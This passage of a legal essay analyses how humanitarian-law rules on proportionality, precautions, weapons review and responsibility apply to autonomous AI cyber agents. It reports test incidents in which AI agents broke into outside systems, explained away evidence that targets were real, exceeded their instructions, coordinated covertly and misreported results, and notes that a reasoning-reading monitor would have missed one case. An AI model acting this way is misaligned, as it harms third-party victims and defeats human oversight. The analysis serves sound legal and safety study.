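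Mythos 5 had evidence that its surroundings were real. Early in the run, the model noted in its reasoning that publishing the package on the real internet would be a real attack and "NOT okay". It then returned to the view that everything was simulated, partly because the machines' clocks showed the year 2026. In July, Anthropic took this reasoning at face value and described the incidents as closer to an operational failure than to a fault in the models, but by September it had changed its view. When researchers edited the record to make it clearer that the setting was real, the model more readily acknowledged that real people might suffer, but it usually continued. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Separate copies of the model that saw the same outputs without the earlier context were much more likely to recognize that the system was real.

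Anthropic therefore describes two faults. One is biased reasoning, in which a model interprets evidence in whatever way lets it continue, and the other is recklessness in pursuit of a task. It regrets using what Claude wrote to make strong claims in July about what Claude believed. Its newer models still behave badly, though less often. In a simulated version of a similar situation, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80 per cent of the time, compared with about 30 per cent for Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1. The newer models did so only after correctly stating that the setting was simulated, so the figures may not predict their behaviour on real networks.

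An internal research model scanned about 9,000 systems and broke into one company's application, then concluded that the company was real and stopped. Anthropic at first found this encouraging. In most later replays from the same point, however, the model continued, so it may have stopped the first time by luck. In the fourth case, from January 2026, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into outside systems after it was unable to abandon its task.

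Unlike in the Hugging Face case, each run in the four cases involved a single agent that did not try to hide what it did. Boundaries other than a lack of internet access could also fail. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) mentions a separate test in which AISI had deliberately given Mythos 5 internet access, and the model still took a series of unauthorised actions.

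### How long it took anyone to notice

OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face incident on 21 July, ten days after the attack began. METR's investigators did not examine how OpenAI detected the attack, so the disclosure date is weak evidence of when someone could first have intervened.

Anthropic staff found the company's first three incidents on 24 July, the day after they started looking. The earliest had happened in April, about three months before. The January incident went unnoticed for about seven months because Anthropic's first search had missed a set of records. Anthropic eventually searched 481 million transcripts and found no further case as serious. The two victims it reached in July had not noticed the intrusions either.

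Anthropic had complete records of every step, but nobody was checking them as the tests ran, so these delays do not mean that agents are hard to watch. It has since built monitors that block harmful actions as they happen, and these reliably caught the same behaviours in its tests. Another type of monitor, which reads a model's reasoning afterwards, would have let the Mythos 5 case through because the monitor treated as true the model's claim that its targets were not real. A human supervisor who relied on an agent's explanation of its targets could be misled in the same way.

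## Judging proportionality when an agent chooses the steps

The rule of proportionality requires a person to forecast the civilian harm from an attack before launching it. The hackers who wiped the KA-SAT modems could have made that forecast, because they knew which program they were sending and roughly how many machines were online. If they had instead released an agent with orders to cut Ukrainian military communications, they would also have had to forecast the agent's later choices, including whether it would erase modems or only block them.

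The difficulty of judging proportionality depends on which choices the commander leaves to the agent. If the commander names one server and lets the agent find its own way in, the harm from losing that server is no harder to forecast than in any other attack, though the agent may damage civilian machines along the way. If the order is to disable whatever the enemy's air defences rely on, the agent also picks the target, and nobody can list the civilians who share that system until the agent has chosen it.

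It is also unclear whether an agent that disables forty servers on one mission has carried out one attack or forty. If each server is a separate attack, a person ought to have weighed each one, which would rule out letting the agent choose its targets. But Article 57 places the duty on those who "plan or decide upon" an attack, and the last human decision is normally to release the agent. On the more workable reading, the commander must weigh, at release, everything a reasonable person would expect the agent to do, and cannot escape the rule by saying that nobody decided to attack a particular server.

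### Weapons that already leave the outcome open

On one view, agents do not change how proportionality is judged, because commanders have always used weapons whose exact effects they could not foresee. Gillard gives the example of cluster munitions, which scatter small bombs over a wide area. Some fail to explode and may injure a civilian months later. A commander cannot know which bombs will fail or who will find them, but can estimate the danger from the failure rate and the location. The ICRC's 1987 commentary lists a weapon's accuracy and the soldiers' technical skill among the factors that determine the danger to civilians. On this view, an agent's error rate would be another such factor.

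Commanders also leave choices to subordinates. Some of the ICRC's experts said that in a planned offensive, commanders weigh proportionality when they approve the operation. If their soldiers then come under fire, nobody repeats the assessment, and the priority is to control and restrain the force they use. A commander could likewise weigh the proportionality of an agent's mission beforehand and rely on built-in limits to restrain the agent.

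This view is right about where the duty lies. The law has never required certainty, and "the agent chose it" is no defence for the person who released the agent. But the comparisons with bomblets and soldiers are both weaker than they look. Soft ground may change how many bomblets fail, but a bomblet does not try something else when it meets an obstacle, as an agent does, and the agent's behaviour depends on what it finds. When Anthropic replayed its 2026 incidents with altered evidence, some models went ahead with an intrusion in one version and stopped in another. Soldiers can recognise an ambulance depot that their orders did not mention, and the law binds them personally.

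If the duty applies to the decision to release the agent, the commander needs good evidence of how the agent behaves in networks like the one under attack. Without any such evidence, the commander cannot make a reasonable forecast.

### What makes the forecast harder

Attackers often know little about who depends on a network, and the effects of a failure are hard to model. The ICRC's background paper notes that forecasting such effects may take engineers or public health specialists. These problems come from networks more than from agents, since a human hacker has the same gaps in knowledge. Autonomy adds to the difficulty mainly when the commander does not specify the target, because the specialists then have no particular system to study.

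A more distinctive problem arises when an agent changes its plan. In July 2026, hundreds of OpenAI's agents attacked an outside company after getting stuck on impossible test tasks. A military agent that could not reach its assigned server might similarly turn to a route, or a target, that nobody had assessed. The agent is the attacker's own weapon, so its unplanned steps are part of the attack, even if the attacker argues that the resulting harm was not its doing. The remaining question is whether the attacker could have foreseen those steps. After the incidents of 2026, it is hard for anyone who releases an agent to claim that they did not expect it to exceed its instructions.

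Agents also make it easy to repeat an action that does a little harm each time. Suppose an agent disables 1,000 military accounts on a shared cloud service, and disabling each one cuts off 20 civilian customers. Cutting off 20 customers would rarely be excessive, but the whole operation cuts off 20,000. If the commander has to weigh everything when releasing the agent, they must weigh the loss of all 20,000 connections against the combined military advantage.

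The same difficulty arises when several commanders each release an agent, because the proportionality rule applies to one attack at a time. Gillard argues that if earlier attacks have damaged water treatment plants, further damage to them weighs more, and that attackers must do what is feasible to keep their information up to date. By that reasoning, an agent sent into a region that has already lost most of its connections would need a stronger military justification than the first agent did, but no commander would have to weigh the total harm from all the attacks.

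The hardest part of a proportionality assessment to delegate is deciding whether harm is "excessive", because civilian harm and military advantage have no common unit. Software can produce a verdict, but courts have decided too few cases for anyone to check it against known right answers. A commander can avoid delegating the judgement by setting a limit, for example by configuring the agent to stop if it expects more than 100 civilian devices to fail. The agent then only has to estimate the number of failures. This works if the commander knows the target, but if the agent chooses it, the same limit may be too high for a payroll server and too low for an air defence network an hour before a raid.

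An agent can also miscount the expected harm. Margulies (2020), in *Autonomous Cyber Capabilities Below and Above the Use of Force Threshold*, describes a model that rated pneumonia patients with asthma as low-risk because they had done well in the past. They had done well because doctors sent them straight to intensive care. An agent could similarly rate hospitals' systems as safe to disrupt if they usually come back quickly after a failure, even though they come back quickly because staff stop other work to restore them.

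These difficulties strain the rule modestly when a person has named the target and seriously when the agent chooses it.

### A small chance of a very large failure

Suppose a commander wants to use an AI agent to disable a military supply server on a commercial network. Tests of the agent suggest a 95 per cent chance that it will also disable 500 civilian devices and a 5 per cent chance that it will get into the shared management system and disable 30,000. The expected number of civilian devices disabled is 0.95 × 500 + 0.05 × 30,000 = 475 + 1,500 = 1,975. Neither outcome would disable 1,975 devices, and the unlikely one accounts for about three quarters of that figure.

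Lawyers disagree about which number the commander should weigh. In Schmitt and Schauss (2019), *Uncertainty in the Law of Targeting*, two American specialists in military law compare the main positions:

| Reading of "expected" harm | Civilian devices to weigh |
|---|---|
| Only harm that is more likely than not counts (experts behind a manual on air and missile warfare) | 500 |
| Harm counts in full if the attacker reasonably expects it, and not at all if it is speculative (majority of the *Tallinn Manual* experts) | 30,000 or 500 |
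| Harm counts in proportion to its probability (minority of the *Tallinn Manual* experts, and Schmitt and Schauss themselves) | 1,975 |

The treaty's history gives some support to leaving out small risks. According to Schmitt and Schauss, the negotiators of 1977 chose "expected to cause", which seems to require more certainty, over "create a risk of". But the rapporteur who presented the text could not explain how the two differed in substance.

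The first two readings produce odd results. If only probable harm counts, a commander may ignore a 49 per cent chance of cutting off 30,000 people. The majority's reading in the *Tallinn Manual* avoids that, because a 49 per cent chance is not speculative, but it makes the result depend on where speculation ends. A 5 per cent failure rate measured in tests is hardly speculative, so the commander would have to treat the rare failure as if it were certain.

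Weighting harm by its probability avoids both problems and is the most convincing reading. Gillard reaches the same result by treating likelihood as a factor in how much weight a harm gets. Prosecutors at the Yugoslavia war crimes tribunal also argued for this reading in 2010, in the case about the shelling aimed at Milan Martić, but one party's argument does not settle the law.

Schmitt and Schauss apply the same discount to the military advantage. They multiply the value of the effect the commander wants by the chance of achieving it, which depends on identifying the target correctly, on damaging it, and on whether the damage leads to the effect. Suppose the agent finds the right server nine times in ten and disables it four times in five, and losing the server has an even chance of delaying the enemy's supplies. The chance of a delay is then 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.5, or 36 per cent. They stress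 that the formula is a way of thinking and that commanders should not apply it mechanically.

That warning matters most for rare, large failures. The figure of 1,975 is based on 30,000 lost connections being sixty times as bad as 500, but they may be much worse than that. When a few hundred devices fail, people can borrow a neighbour's connection or drive to the next town. When a whole region goes offline, they have no substitute, and the failure is more likely to reach emergency services. If the commander gives each device in the large failure three times the weight, the total rises from 1,975 to 4,975. Under IHL, commanders should therefore weigh the average, with the worst case counted at its full seriousness. No rule sets a worst case that is always unacceptable, so a large enough advantage could justify a small risk of a disastrous failure.

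Legal experts also disagree about how to decide whether 1,975 or 4,975 lost connections would be excessive. Schmitt and Schauss agree with the air warfare experts that the harm must significantly outweigh the advantage. Gillard finds no indication in the law that the imbalance must be significant. If the expected harm only slightly outweighed the advantage, a commander could lawfully release the agent under the first view but not under the second.

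### Where the 5 per cent comes from

The calculation depends on someone's estimate of a small probability, the chance of the large failure. The expected number is 795 if the true chance is 1 per cent and 6,400 if it is 20 per cent.

Testing can narrow the range only slowly. If engineers rehearse the attack 59 times on a copy of the network without a large failure, they can say with 95 per cent confidence that the failure rate is below 5 per cent. After 12 rehearsals without one, the number of runs that GPT-6.2 Astra had on Britain's hardest test range, they can say with the same confidence only that the rate is below about 22 per cent. At a rate of 22 per cent, the expected number would be about 7,000. These figures also assume that the copy resembles the real network, which the attacker may never have seen from the inside.

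Counting only probable harm has another weakness when such releases are repeated. A commander could ignore the 5 per cent risk at every release, yet the chance of at least one large failure passes 50 per cent at the fourteenth release and reaches 64 per cent by the twentieth. A planner who decides on all 20 at once should weigh the total expected harm, 39,500 devices, against the combined advantage.

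A commander who has good evidence for the 5 per cent figure and reasonably judges the harm acceptable does not break the rule even if the large failure happens. Releasing the agent without any estimate is much harder to defend, even if only 500 devices fail.

### Agents that find out who depends on a network

Agents could also make compliance easier. An agent inside a network can read configuration files and traffic records far faster than people can. It might discover that a military server shares its power supply or login system with a clinic, which a human team working to a deadline might never have checked. The agent could then stop one program instead of erasing the whole machine.

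This would also change what the law requires of attackers. Some of the ICRC's experts wanted to leave out remote harm partly because tracing it takes time and staff that commanders may lack in a fast-moving conflict. If an agent can trace that harm in an hour, this reason is much weaker. A state with such agents would have to count harm that a poorly equipped enemy could not reasonably foresee.

There is little evidence so far that agents can do this reliably. The test ranges where they have performed well had no civilians. In the 2025 espionage campaign, Claude reported passwords that did not work, and an agent that makes such errors may also invent or miss a link to a hospital. Even an accurate map of connections might show that a clinic uses a particular line but not whether patients would be in danger without it.

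Defenders can mislead agents too. Margulies imagines a state that alters its code and images so that an intruding agent cannot tell a government network from a civilian one. He proposes having several differently trained models check one another, since fooling all of them is harder than fooling one. That should help, though models that learned from similar data may make the same mistakes.

This approach is most promising if mapping and attacking are separate operations. One agent copies information about the network, which most states do not consider an attack. A person studies the results, names a target and sets limits before releasing a second agent to act, so the person's forecast again comes before the attack and concerns a known target. However, this takes time, and speed is one of the main reasons for using agents. The mapping also helps an attacker who wants to cause as much disruption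 as possible, so better information reduces harm only if the commander uses it for that purpose.

### Margulies's margin of appreciation

Margulies, an American law professor, proposes giving more leeway to states that take four precautions when using autonomous agents. A state should map the adversary's networks in advance, by espionage if necessary, and use more than one model or sensor so that each can catch the others' errors. It should also regularly review how its agents perform and help to repair collateral damage. If the effects of its response somewhat exceeded what strict proportionality allows, other states and courts would give it a degree of deference. Margulies calls this a "margin of appreciation", a term he takes from the European Court of Human Rights.

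Margulies allows this margin to states responding to another state's wrongdoing, either in self-defence under the UN Charter or through countermeasures, which are otherwise unlawful steps meant to make the other state comply with international law. He relies mainly on the *Air Service* arbitration of 1978. France had stopped an American airline from switching to a smaller plane in London on a flight to Paris, and the United States threatened to block Air France's flights from Paris to Los Angeles. The tribunal held that the threat was not clearly disproportionate, because judging proportionality "can at best be accomplished by approximation". Margulies argues that if victim states had to match the wrong exactly, they would have to do less than the law allows to be sure of complying, and the wrongdoer would gain from having acted first.

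The reasoning behind the margin does not apply to attackers in war. In *Air Service* the tribunal compared a response with the wrong that had provoked it. The IHL rule compares harm to civilians with military advantage, and it applies equally to aggressor and victim. In the war over Ukraine, Russia would get the margin as well as Ukraine, and the civilians who bore the extra harm would have done nothing to provoke it. Commanders also already have some latitude in judging what is excessive, and a second margin would leave little of the rule. Precautions and proportionality are separate duties, so care in planning cannot make excessive harm lawful.

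Margulies does not claim that IHL gives attackers this margin. He says that the four precautions would satisfy the separate duty to take precautions in attack. He also argues that an attacker's willingness to supply a software patch promptly should reduce the harm that counts in the proportionality assessment. This second claim is doubtful. The attacker may never get to make the repair, a wiped modem that cannot join its network cannot download a patch, and few governments would install software sent by an enemy during a war. Margulies suggests passing patches through a neutral body similar to the ICRC, but concedes that repair is the least practicable of his four steps.

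His most useful idea for attackers is that the release of an agent can itself be evidence. If a state could not map the network and so cannot be reasonably certain that its agent will avoid excessive harm, he would treat the release as grounds for inferring that the state broke the rule. In the supply server example, a commander who had mapped the network and rehearsed the attack dozens of times could defend the 5 per cent figure in court. Without that work, the commander would have no basis for the figure, and a court could reasonably infer that nobody had made a serious forecast.

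## Precautions and legal review for autonomous agents

A commander who has a sound forecast of civilian harm must still take every feasible precaution to reduce it. Most of these duties fall on the people who plan or decide upon an attack, but an autonomous agent may choose its route, its method and sometimes its target after they have decided. Many precautions therefore have to be taken before release, through the limits these people set and the tests the state runs before it adopts the agent.

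Most precautionary duties apply only if the operation is an attack. In the Lieber Institute's *AI-Enabled Offensive Cyber Operations* (2025), Pouw and Pijpers imagine two allies releasing the same AI-driven malware against a common enemy. The malware finds and disables many military systems by itself, and the failures spread to civilian systems with severe consequences. One ally treats this as an attack and must apply all the targeting rules, while the other does not and owes only constant care to spare civilians. Pouw and Pijpers fear that states will design agents to do as much as possible while staying just below the threshold for an attack.

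They also warn against blaming AI for older difficulties. "Excessive" and "feasible" were vague long before anyone used AI, and it was already hard to tell who was using a network. They think AI changes human oversight, which still works in planning but weakens when software selects targets, carries out the attack and monitors the results. Participants in a November 2025 workshop described by the Lieber Institute reached a similar conclusion, that AI changes the scale of cyber operations but not their nature, though some thought the technology was moving too fast for anyone to be sure. An expert panel held that September, summarised in the Lieber Institute's *Gaps and Seams in the Law of Armed Conflict* (2025), also thought the existing rules still fit. It concluded that people who use AI must think about machine error earlier and more often.

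### Verifying a target that the agent finds

Suppose a commander orders an agent to disable the server that holds a missile brigade's supply records on a commercial cloud service. Nobody knows the server's address yet, but the attacker must do everything feasible to verify that the server is a military objective.

The safest arrangement is for the agent to stop when it finds a likely target server and send the evidence to a person, who decides whether to attack. That person should see the files or settings the agent found as well as its summary, since agents sometimes misreport. If the agent cannot contact anyone during the operation, people can verify a description of the target beforehand, such as any server that holds a security certificate issued only to the brigade. This works if anything that matches the description is certain to be military.

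An order to disable any server that looks military is much harder to defend, because no person has verified the targets. Pouw and Pijpers point out that proxies can disguise who is using a server. In the 2026 test incidents, one model treated a matching company name as enough evidence to break in. An attacker must also presume that an object is civilian when in doubt, so an agent should stop when its evidence is weak.

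Participants in the November 2025 workshop thought that a fast operation leaves fewer feasible precautions, so a commander might sometimes reasonably rely on an AI system's output without checking it. Human Rights Watch's *Addressing Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026) warns that the speed and scale of AI-assisted attacks can make meaningful precautions difficult or impossible. The workshop's argument is fair for a defender whose agent has seconds to respond to an intrusion, but weak for an attacker who has prepared for months and could have scheduled time for a person to check the output.

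### Limits set before release

The duty to choose means and methods that reduce civilian harm applies first to the decision to use an agent at all. If a script aimed at one machine would give the same advantage with less risk to civilians, the attacker must use the script where that is feasible. An attacker who does use an agent can set limits on it. In the example of the supply server, they might look like this:

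| Limit | Example | How it might fail |
|---|---|---|
| Target list | Act only on servers that hold the brigade's certificate | A civilian contractor has a copy of the certificate |
| Network boundary | Stay within one block of addresses | The cloud company reassigns some addresses to other customers |
| Expiry date | Stop after 72 hours | The machine's clock is wrong |
| Forbidden effects | Never erase data or change the shared login system | A permitted action has the same effect |

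How the attacker enforces a limit matters as much as what the limit covers. A model may misinterpret a written instruction, but a separate program can check each command and block those outside the limit, however the model interprets it. Withholding the passwords needed to erase data has a similar effect. Such controls are easiest to run on the attacker's own machines. For code that operates inside the enemy's network, programmers can encrypt the destructive part so that only the intended machine's identifying details will unlock it.

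Some effects of autonomous agents are worth forbidding even if nobody expects them. The Asser Institute's *Can AI independently decide to commit wartime treachery?* (2025) summarises an argument by Jonathan Kwik and Adriaan Wiese about agents that defend military networks. Such an agent might learn that attackers break off when its network resembles a Red Cross website, and start imitating one without being told to. NUS CIL's *AI Manual Workshop* (2026) describes an April 2026 meeting in Singapore where Dora Velenczei proposed examining which signals a system can send and what its training rewards, having a red team test it, and requiring human oversight whenever protected signs are involved. For most cyber agents, a flat ban on imitating protected organisations would be simpler, and it would not prevent an army from doing anything lawful.

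Before releasing an agent, the commander can rank targets of similar military value by the danger to civilians, but the ranking becomes outdated if the agent waits for weeks. Eric Talbot Jensen, in a chapter of *Autonomous Cyber Capabilities under International Law* (2021), edited by Liivoja and Väljataga, argues that an agent left to choose among such targets must be able to choose correctly, and that the state should test this beforehand. Agents change little about the duty to warn.

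### Recalling an agent that is out of contact

The duty to cancel or suspend an attack that turns out to be unlawful continues after an agent is released. Jensen concludes that every autonomous system must be able to stop an attack, whether the reason comes from its operators or its own observations. He accepts that a shell cannot be recalled once fired.

An agent that finishes its work in seconds is much like a shell, but circumstances can change while an agent waits inside a network for three weeks. The army may move its records elsewhere, a clinic may rent space on the same server, or the two sides may agree to a ceasefire.

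Operators can recall a waiting agent only if they can reach it, and every message gives the defenders something to detect. If the defenders notice the traffic, they can remove the agent, fix the flaw it used and search for others, so commanders will want it to stay silent. Commanders could argue that contact is not a feasible precaution if it would defeat the attack, since feasibility takes military considerations into account. But the treaty does not attach the word "feasible" to the duty to cancel. That duty, however, arises only when a problem "becomes apparent", and a commander who cuts all contact may never learn of one. The duty of constant care is a better basis for objecting to cutting contact. The September 2025 panel thought commanders must watch for signs that an AI system is behaving in unintended ways and decide in real time whether its use is still lawful.

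One way to reduce the conflict is to have the agent continue only while it keeps receiving permission, so that the attack ends if the link fails. The remaining risk depends on how often the agent checks for permission. An agent that disables ten machines an hour could disable 240 before a recall reaches it if it checks once a day, but only ten if it checks every hour. A commander who wants fewer messages can limit this risk by making the agent work more slowly or expire sooner.

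Model size also affects how easily an agent can be stopped. The most capable models need more computing power than an intruder could easily use unnoticed on someone else's machines, so an attacker would normally run the model on its own systems and send commands over the network. Cutting the link then stops the agent, though not a wiper it has already started. Smaller models that can run entirely inside the enemy's network are harder to stop.

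*Autonomous Cyber Weapons as AI-Enabled Digital Harms* (Nayak, Malik and colleagues, 2026) proposes a score for human control that gives the most weight, 30 per cent, to the ability to override a system. A system gets full marks on that measure only if a designated operator can stop it at any time, and half marks if stopping it depends on a channel that may not work during the operation. The paper presents its weights as illustrative, but the distinction is still useful because an army may have tested its stop command only on a network where the link always worked.

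### Margulies's four precautions

Margulies groups the precautions for autonomous agents into reconnaissance, coordination, repairs and review. He presents them partly as law that ought to exist, though he expects the law to move towards them.

Margulies's duty of reconnaissance goes furthest in peacetime. He argues that states must spy on an adversary's networks beforehand if they can, even if someone has to carry a USB stick into the other country. In his example, a state called Arcadia plants software in Pacifica's government networks. When Pacifica attacks, the software helps Arcadia avoid blaming a third state and respond in proportion. The core of this duty is uncontroversial in wartime, because attackers must use the information reasonably available to them, but its extension to peacetime is doubtful. The *Tallinn Manual* experts could not agree whether sending a person to do this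 would violate the other state's sovereignty. Pacifica also could not tell whether the software was there to watch or to attack, and in Margulies's example it can do both.

For coordination, he wants at least one of the systems that check one another to watch the main agent. He compares this with the Boeing 737 Max, whose software relied on a single sensor that exaggerated the risk of a stall and pushed the aircraft's nose down, causing two crashes. He expects any loss of speed from adding a monitor to be small. The monitor needs to be independent in practice as well as in design. The agents that broke into Hugging Face coordinated through a shared service that was not meant for messaging, so an agent should have no way of influencing its monitor.

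Repairs matter most for states outside the conflict. If Arcadia's agent damages systems in Ruritania, Margulies would require Arcadia to supply a patch where feasible. The rules on precautions in attack contain no such duty, and he acknowledges that repairs depart furthest from existing law. However, the existing duty to choose less harmful methods can require an agent to make later repair possible, for example by saving the settings it changes, or by encrypting files and keeping the key.

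Finally, states should regularly review how their agents perform. Margulies wants reviewers who are independent of the chain of command and have help from civilian engineers. If the results are serious enough, the reviewers should ask whether the state ought to use such agents at all. Since a model's reasoning is hard to read directly, he suggests changing its inputs one at a time to see what alters its decision. Anthropic's researchers did something similar when they replayed the 2026 incidents. The method needs detailed records of the agent's inputs and actions, which an agent that never reports back will not provide.

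### Whether a person must judge each attack

A commander can take most of these precautions before release. Lawyers disagree about whether existing law then requires a person to judge each attack as it happens.

The argument for a fresh judgement starts from the language of the rules. Deciding whether harm is excessive or a target is doubtful requires evaluating the circumstances at the time, which a list written earlier may not capture. In a 2018 statement to a UN group of government experts on autonomous weapons, the ICRC said that those who plan, decide upon and carry out attacks must make certain judgements. It wanted a close connection between the user's intention and the eventual effects of a specific attack. The researchers Heather Roff and Richard Moyes write that a person who presses a button whenever a computer suggests it, without understanding the situation, is not really in control.

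Jensen replies that Article 57 does not require human judgement at the moment of attack. It applies to "those who plan or decide", which includes commanders far from the weapon. At the conference that drafted the Protocol, Switzerland complained that the phrase might put too much responsibility on junior soldiers, but most delegations wanted a single rule for every level of command. Jensen also borrows an example from the scholar Merel Ekelhof, in which a fighter pilot takes off with a target already loaded into the aircraft's computer. Cloud hides the ground, and the pilot releases the bomb without seeing the target or checking the intelligence. Such attacks are routine, and they are lawful because other people verified the target earlier. The Pentagon's chief lawyer, Paul Ney, argued in 2019 that human control can help an army obey the law but is not an end in itself.

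The pilot example is good evidence that the person nearest the weapon need not make the judgement. But a planning staff, including a lawyer, had already examined that particular target, so the example does not show that the judgement can be omitted. It therefore does not cover an agent that finds a server no one has examined.

The better reading is that a person must judge each attack but may do so before the agent is released, and may cover many targets in one decision if enough is known about them. Releasing an agent against servers identified by a reliable certificate can meet that standard. If the commander knows too little to verify the targets or forecast the harm, the agent should not be released unless someone will approve the attack later. The UN group has moved in a similar direction, from demands for "meaningful human control" over every attack towards judgement and control suited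 to the context. According to Bode (2026), the group's 2026 draft sets out specific measures for putting human judgement and control into practice.

That draft may not help much with cyber agents. Lundgren and Wood (2026), in *Defining Autonomous Weapon Systems*, report that the group's agreed definition covers lethal weapons, meaning those that can engage a target in a way that results in loss of life. An agent that wipes modems would usually fall outside it. State practice also does not support a general rule of separate approval. *Beyond Human-in-the-Loop*, a post on the Lieber Institute's Articles of War, calls the requirement that a person approve every lethal engagement "effectively dead" because of the war in Ukraine.

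### What a legal review tests

Article 36 of the Protocol requires a state that studies, develops, acquires or adopts a new weapon, means or method of warfare to determine whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances. During the drafting, some states proposed an international body to assess new weapons, but the idea won little support, according to the Lieber Institute's *Legal Reviews of Military Artificial Intelligence Capabilities* (2025). Each state therefore reviews its own weapons. Its conclusions do not bind other states, and Article 36 does not oblige it to publish them.

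The article binds only states that have joined the Protocol. Some lawyers think customary law imposes a narrower duty on all states, to check that new weapons are lawful before using them. The United States conducts reviews under its own rules. Under the Pentagon's law of war manual, these reviews cover cyber weapons, but not every cyber capability is a weapon. A directive on autonomous weapons also requires senior officials to verify, before formal development begins, that a system allows appropriate human judgement. Liivoja and Väljataga write in their introduction that the drafters of the directive's original version left out cyber capabilities because they lacked time and feared complicating the subject.

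The first difficulty is deciding whether an agent is a weapon. The Protocol does not define the word, and some scholars classify malicious code as a method of warfare because it causes harm only when the target machine carries out its instructions. If customary law requires review only of weapons and other means of warfare, a state outside the Protocol could skip the review for code classified as a method. An agent built purely for spying would normally need no review. But a state that adds destructive tools to a spying agent should have to review it regardless of how it is classified, since the state has plainly acquired something new to attack with.

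In the same book, Alec Tattersall and Damian Copeland, two Australian specialists in weapons law, explain that reviewers first describe a system's design, performance and "normal or expected use", rather than every conceivable misuse. They then ask whether any treaty bans it, whether it causes unnecessary suffering, whether it is indiscriminate by nature, and how it affects the environment. For an agent, reviewers would also need to know how it chooses its actions, how people can override it and what data shaped it. If the agent writes its own code, nobody can list every way it might cause harm. Tattersall and Copeland suggest reviewing its predictable effects instead, and restricting or prohibiting the agent if reviewers cannot predict or limit its effects.

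Jensen thinks the law poses no insurmountable obstacle to autonomous weapons as long as states review them rigorously. Margulies, however, describes Article 36 review as a low threshold, which a weapon passes if the state can identify some lawful way to use it. An agent that could safely disable one isolated military network would pass, though releasing it on a commercial cloud might be reckless. A review can therefore show what an agent is fit for, but it cannot replace the precautions for a particular attack. Buchan (2026) argues that a properly conducted review should also tell commanders how they can use complex technology lawfully. For agents, the most useful result would be a list of conditions for use, based on evidence such as which kinds of network the tests covered and how often the agent exceeded its limits.

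### Why one review is not enough

An AI agent that passes a legal review today may behave differently next year, whereas a rifle will work in much the same way. The agent's developer may replace the underlying model with a newer version that has different weaknesses. The army may connect it to new tools, so that an agent reviewed for copying files can now erase them. Even if the software stays the same, the agent may encounter a network unlike any in the tests and behave differently there, as Anthropic's models did when researchers altered the evidence given to them.

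Systems that learn during use are the hardest to review. Lundgren and Wood think systems that alter their own programs in real time almost certainly cannot undergo the testing an army needs before fielding a weapon. Most current agents do not alter their underlying model as they work, but they gather information and write themselves notes that change what they do next. Reviewers can test a fixed version of such an agent, but only in a sample of the situations it may face.

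Ordinary cyber weapons already raise part of the problem. Programmers often build them for a single operation, and Tattersall and Copeland think that reusing one in a different setting would probably require another review. They add that such tools rarely report back, so reviewers have to rely on testing and training data. In *Legal Reviews of War Algorithms*, Vestner and Borgesano (2025) use the timing of reviews for evolving cyber weapons as a guide to when AI tools that learn should trigger a review.

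At the Singapore workshop, Anviksha Pachori argued that Article 36 reviews are insufficient because autonomous systems keep evolving after deployment. She proposed "IHL by Design", which means building in safeguards from the start and reviewing the system continuously afterwards. Sze Hong Lam doubted that engineers could fully encode the law of armed conflict, because it is often ambiguous and open to competing interpretations. That is a good reason to build in simple limits, such as a boundary or an expiry date, and to let people judge whether civilian harm would be "excessive". NUS CIL organised the meeting to contribute to a West Point manual on AI in warfare, due in 2028, which is meant to clarify existing law without creating new law.

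A full legal review before every operation would be slow, and armies would be tempted to skip it. A workable rule would require a new review when the model, its tools or its intended kind of target changes, and a shorter test on a copy of the network before each release. Armies do not seem close to this. Human Rights Watch finds that they are adopting AI faster than they can test it, and so are testing it on the battlefield. The November 2025 workshop concluded that commanders will struggle to judge whether relying on such tools is reasonable until they have better ways to monitor them.

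### What states have published

Nayak and colleagues wrote in October 2026 that no state had publicly reviewed an AI cyber weapon. In 2021 Tattersall and Copeland counted fourteen states that had acknowledged conducting legal reviews of weapons in general, and four more, including China and Russia, that had claimed to do so in UN discussions. Far fewer, including Britain, Australia and the United States, had said that they reviewed cyber capabilities.

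Although no reviews have been published, some states may have carried them out. States rarely publish reviews of any weapon, and a detailed account of a cyber tool could help an enemy block it. But without published reviews, outsiders cannot check whether a state tested an agent on realistic networks or merely found one lawful use for it.

Nayak and colleagues propose that review panels include an independent specialist in AI governance and that states deposit their findings with the ICRC within 90 days of an agent becoming ready for use. States are unlikely to hand over details of working cyber weapons. They could more easily publish their methods, including the kinds of network they test on, the failure rate they accept and the changes that lead to a new review.

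## Who is responsible for what an autonomous agent does

An agent that passed its legal review might attack an army's supply server and also wipe a hospital's records on the same cloud service. The state that released the agent may owe compensation, and the people who built, approved or launched it may face trial for a war crime. Autonomy changes little about state responsibility, but it can make convicting a person much harder.

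### The state

Under Article 91 of Additional Protocol I, a state at war is responsible for all acts by members of its armed forces and must pay compensation for violations if the case demands it. The 1907 Hague Convention on land warfare contains a similar rule. In 2001 the UN's International Law Commission, a body of legal experts, finished a general text on state responsibility, which is not a treaty but is often used by courts as evidence of customary law. Under its Article 7, a state is responsible for its officials' acts even if they exceed their authority or disobey instructions, provided they act in an official capacity. For example, if a gunner shells a village against orders, the shelling is still an act of the state.

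An agent is neither an official nor a soldier, so these rules do not apply to it directly. Haataja (2024), in *Autonomous Cyber Capabilities and International Law on the Use of Force*, treats such software as a tool. On this view, autonomy is a way of exercising control in advance, because people write the software, give it a goal and switch it on. Releasing the agent is the state's own act, and whatever the agent does afterwards is an effect of that act, even if its instructions forbade it. This view is persuasive because a state that is responsible for a soldier who disobeys orders should also be responsible for its own software when it malfunctions.

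The state is liable only if it also broke a rule. Haataja argues that, outside the law of targeting, the lawfulness of a cyber operation generally depends on the nature and extent of its effects. Under the IHL rules on attacks, it depends more on what the attacker could expect and which precautions were feasible. If the commander had tested the agent thoroughly and had no reason to expect harm to the hospital, the state may have caused that harm without breaking those rules. It may still choose to pay compensation. In 1999 American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, which planners had mistaken for a Yugoslav arms agency. The United States never denied that the bombing was its own act, but called it a mistake. It paid $28 million for the damage and $4.5 million to the victims and their families.

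Haataja thinks attackers generally know the foreseeable effects of an offensive operation in advance. That was a fair description of Stuxnet, which Haataja counts as autonomous, but it fits AI agents less well after the test incidents of 2026. Haataja sees more difficulty with defensive software that hacks back automatically, since it would have to make complex legal and factual assessments by itself.

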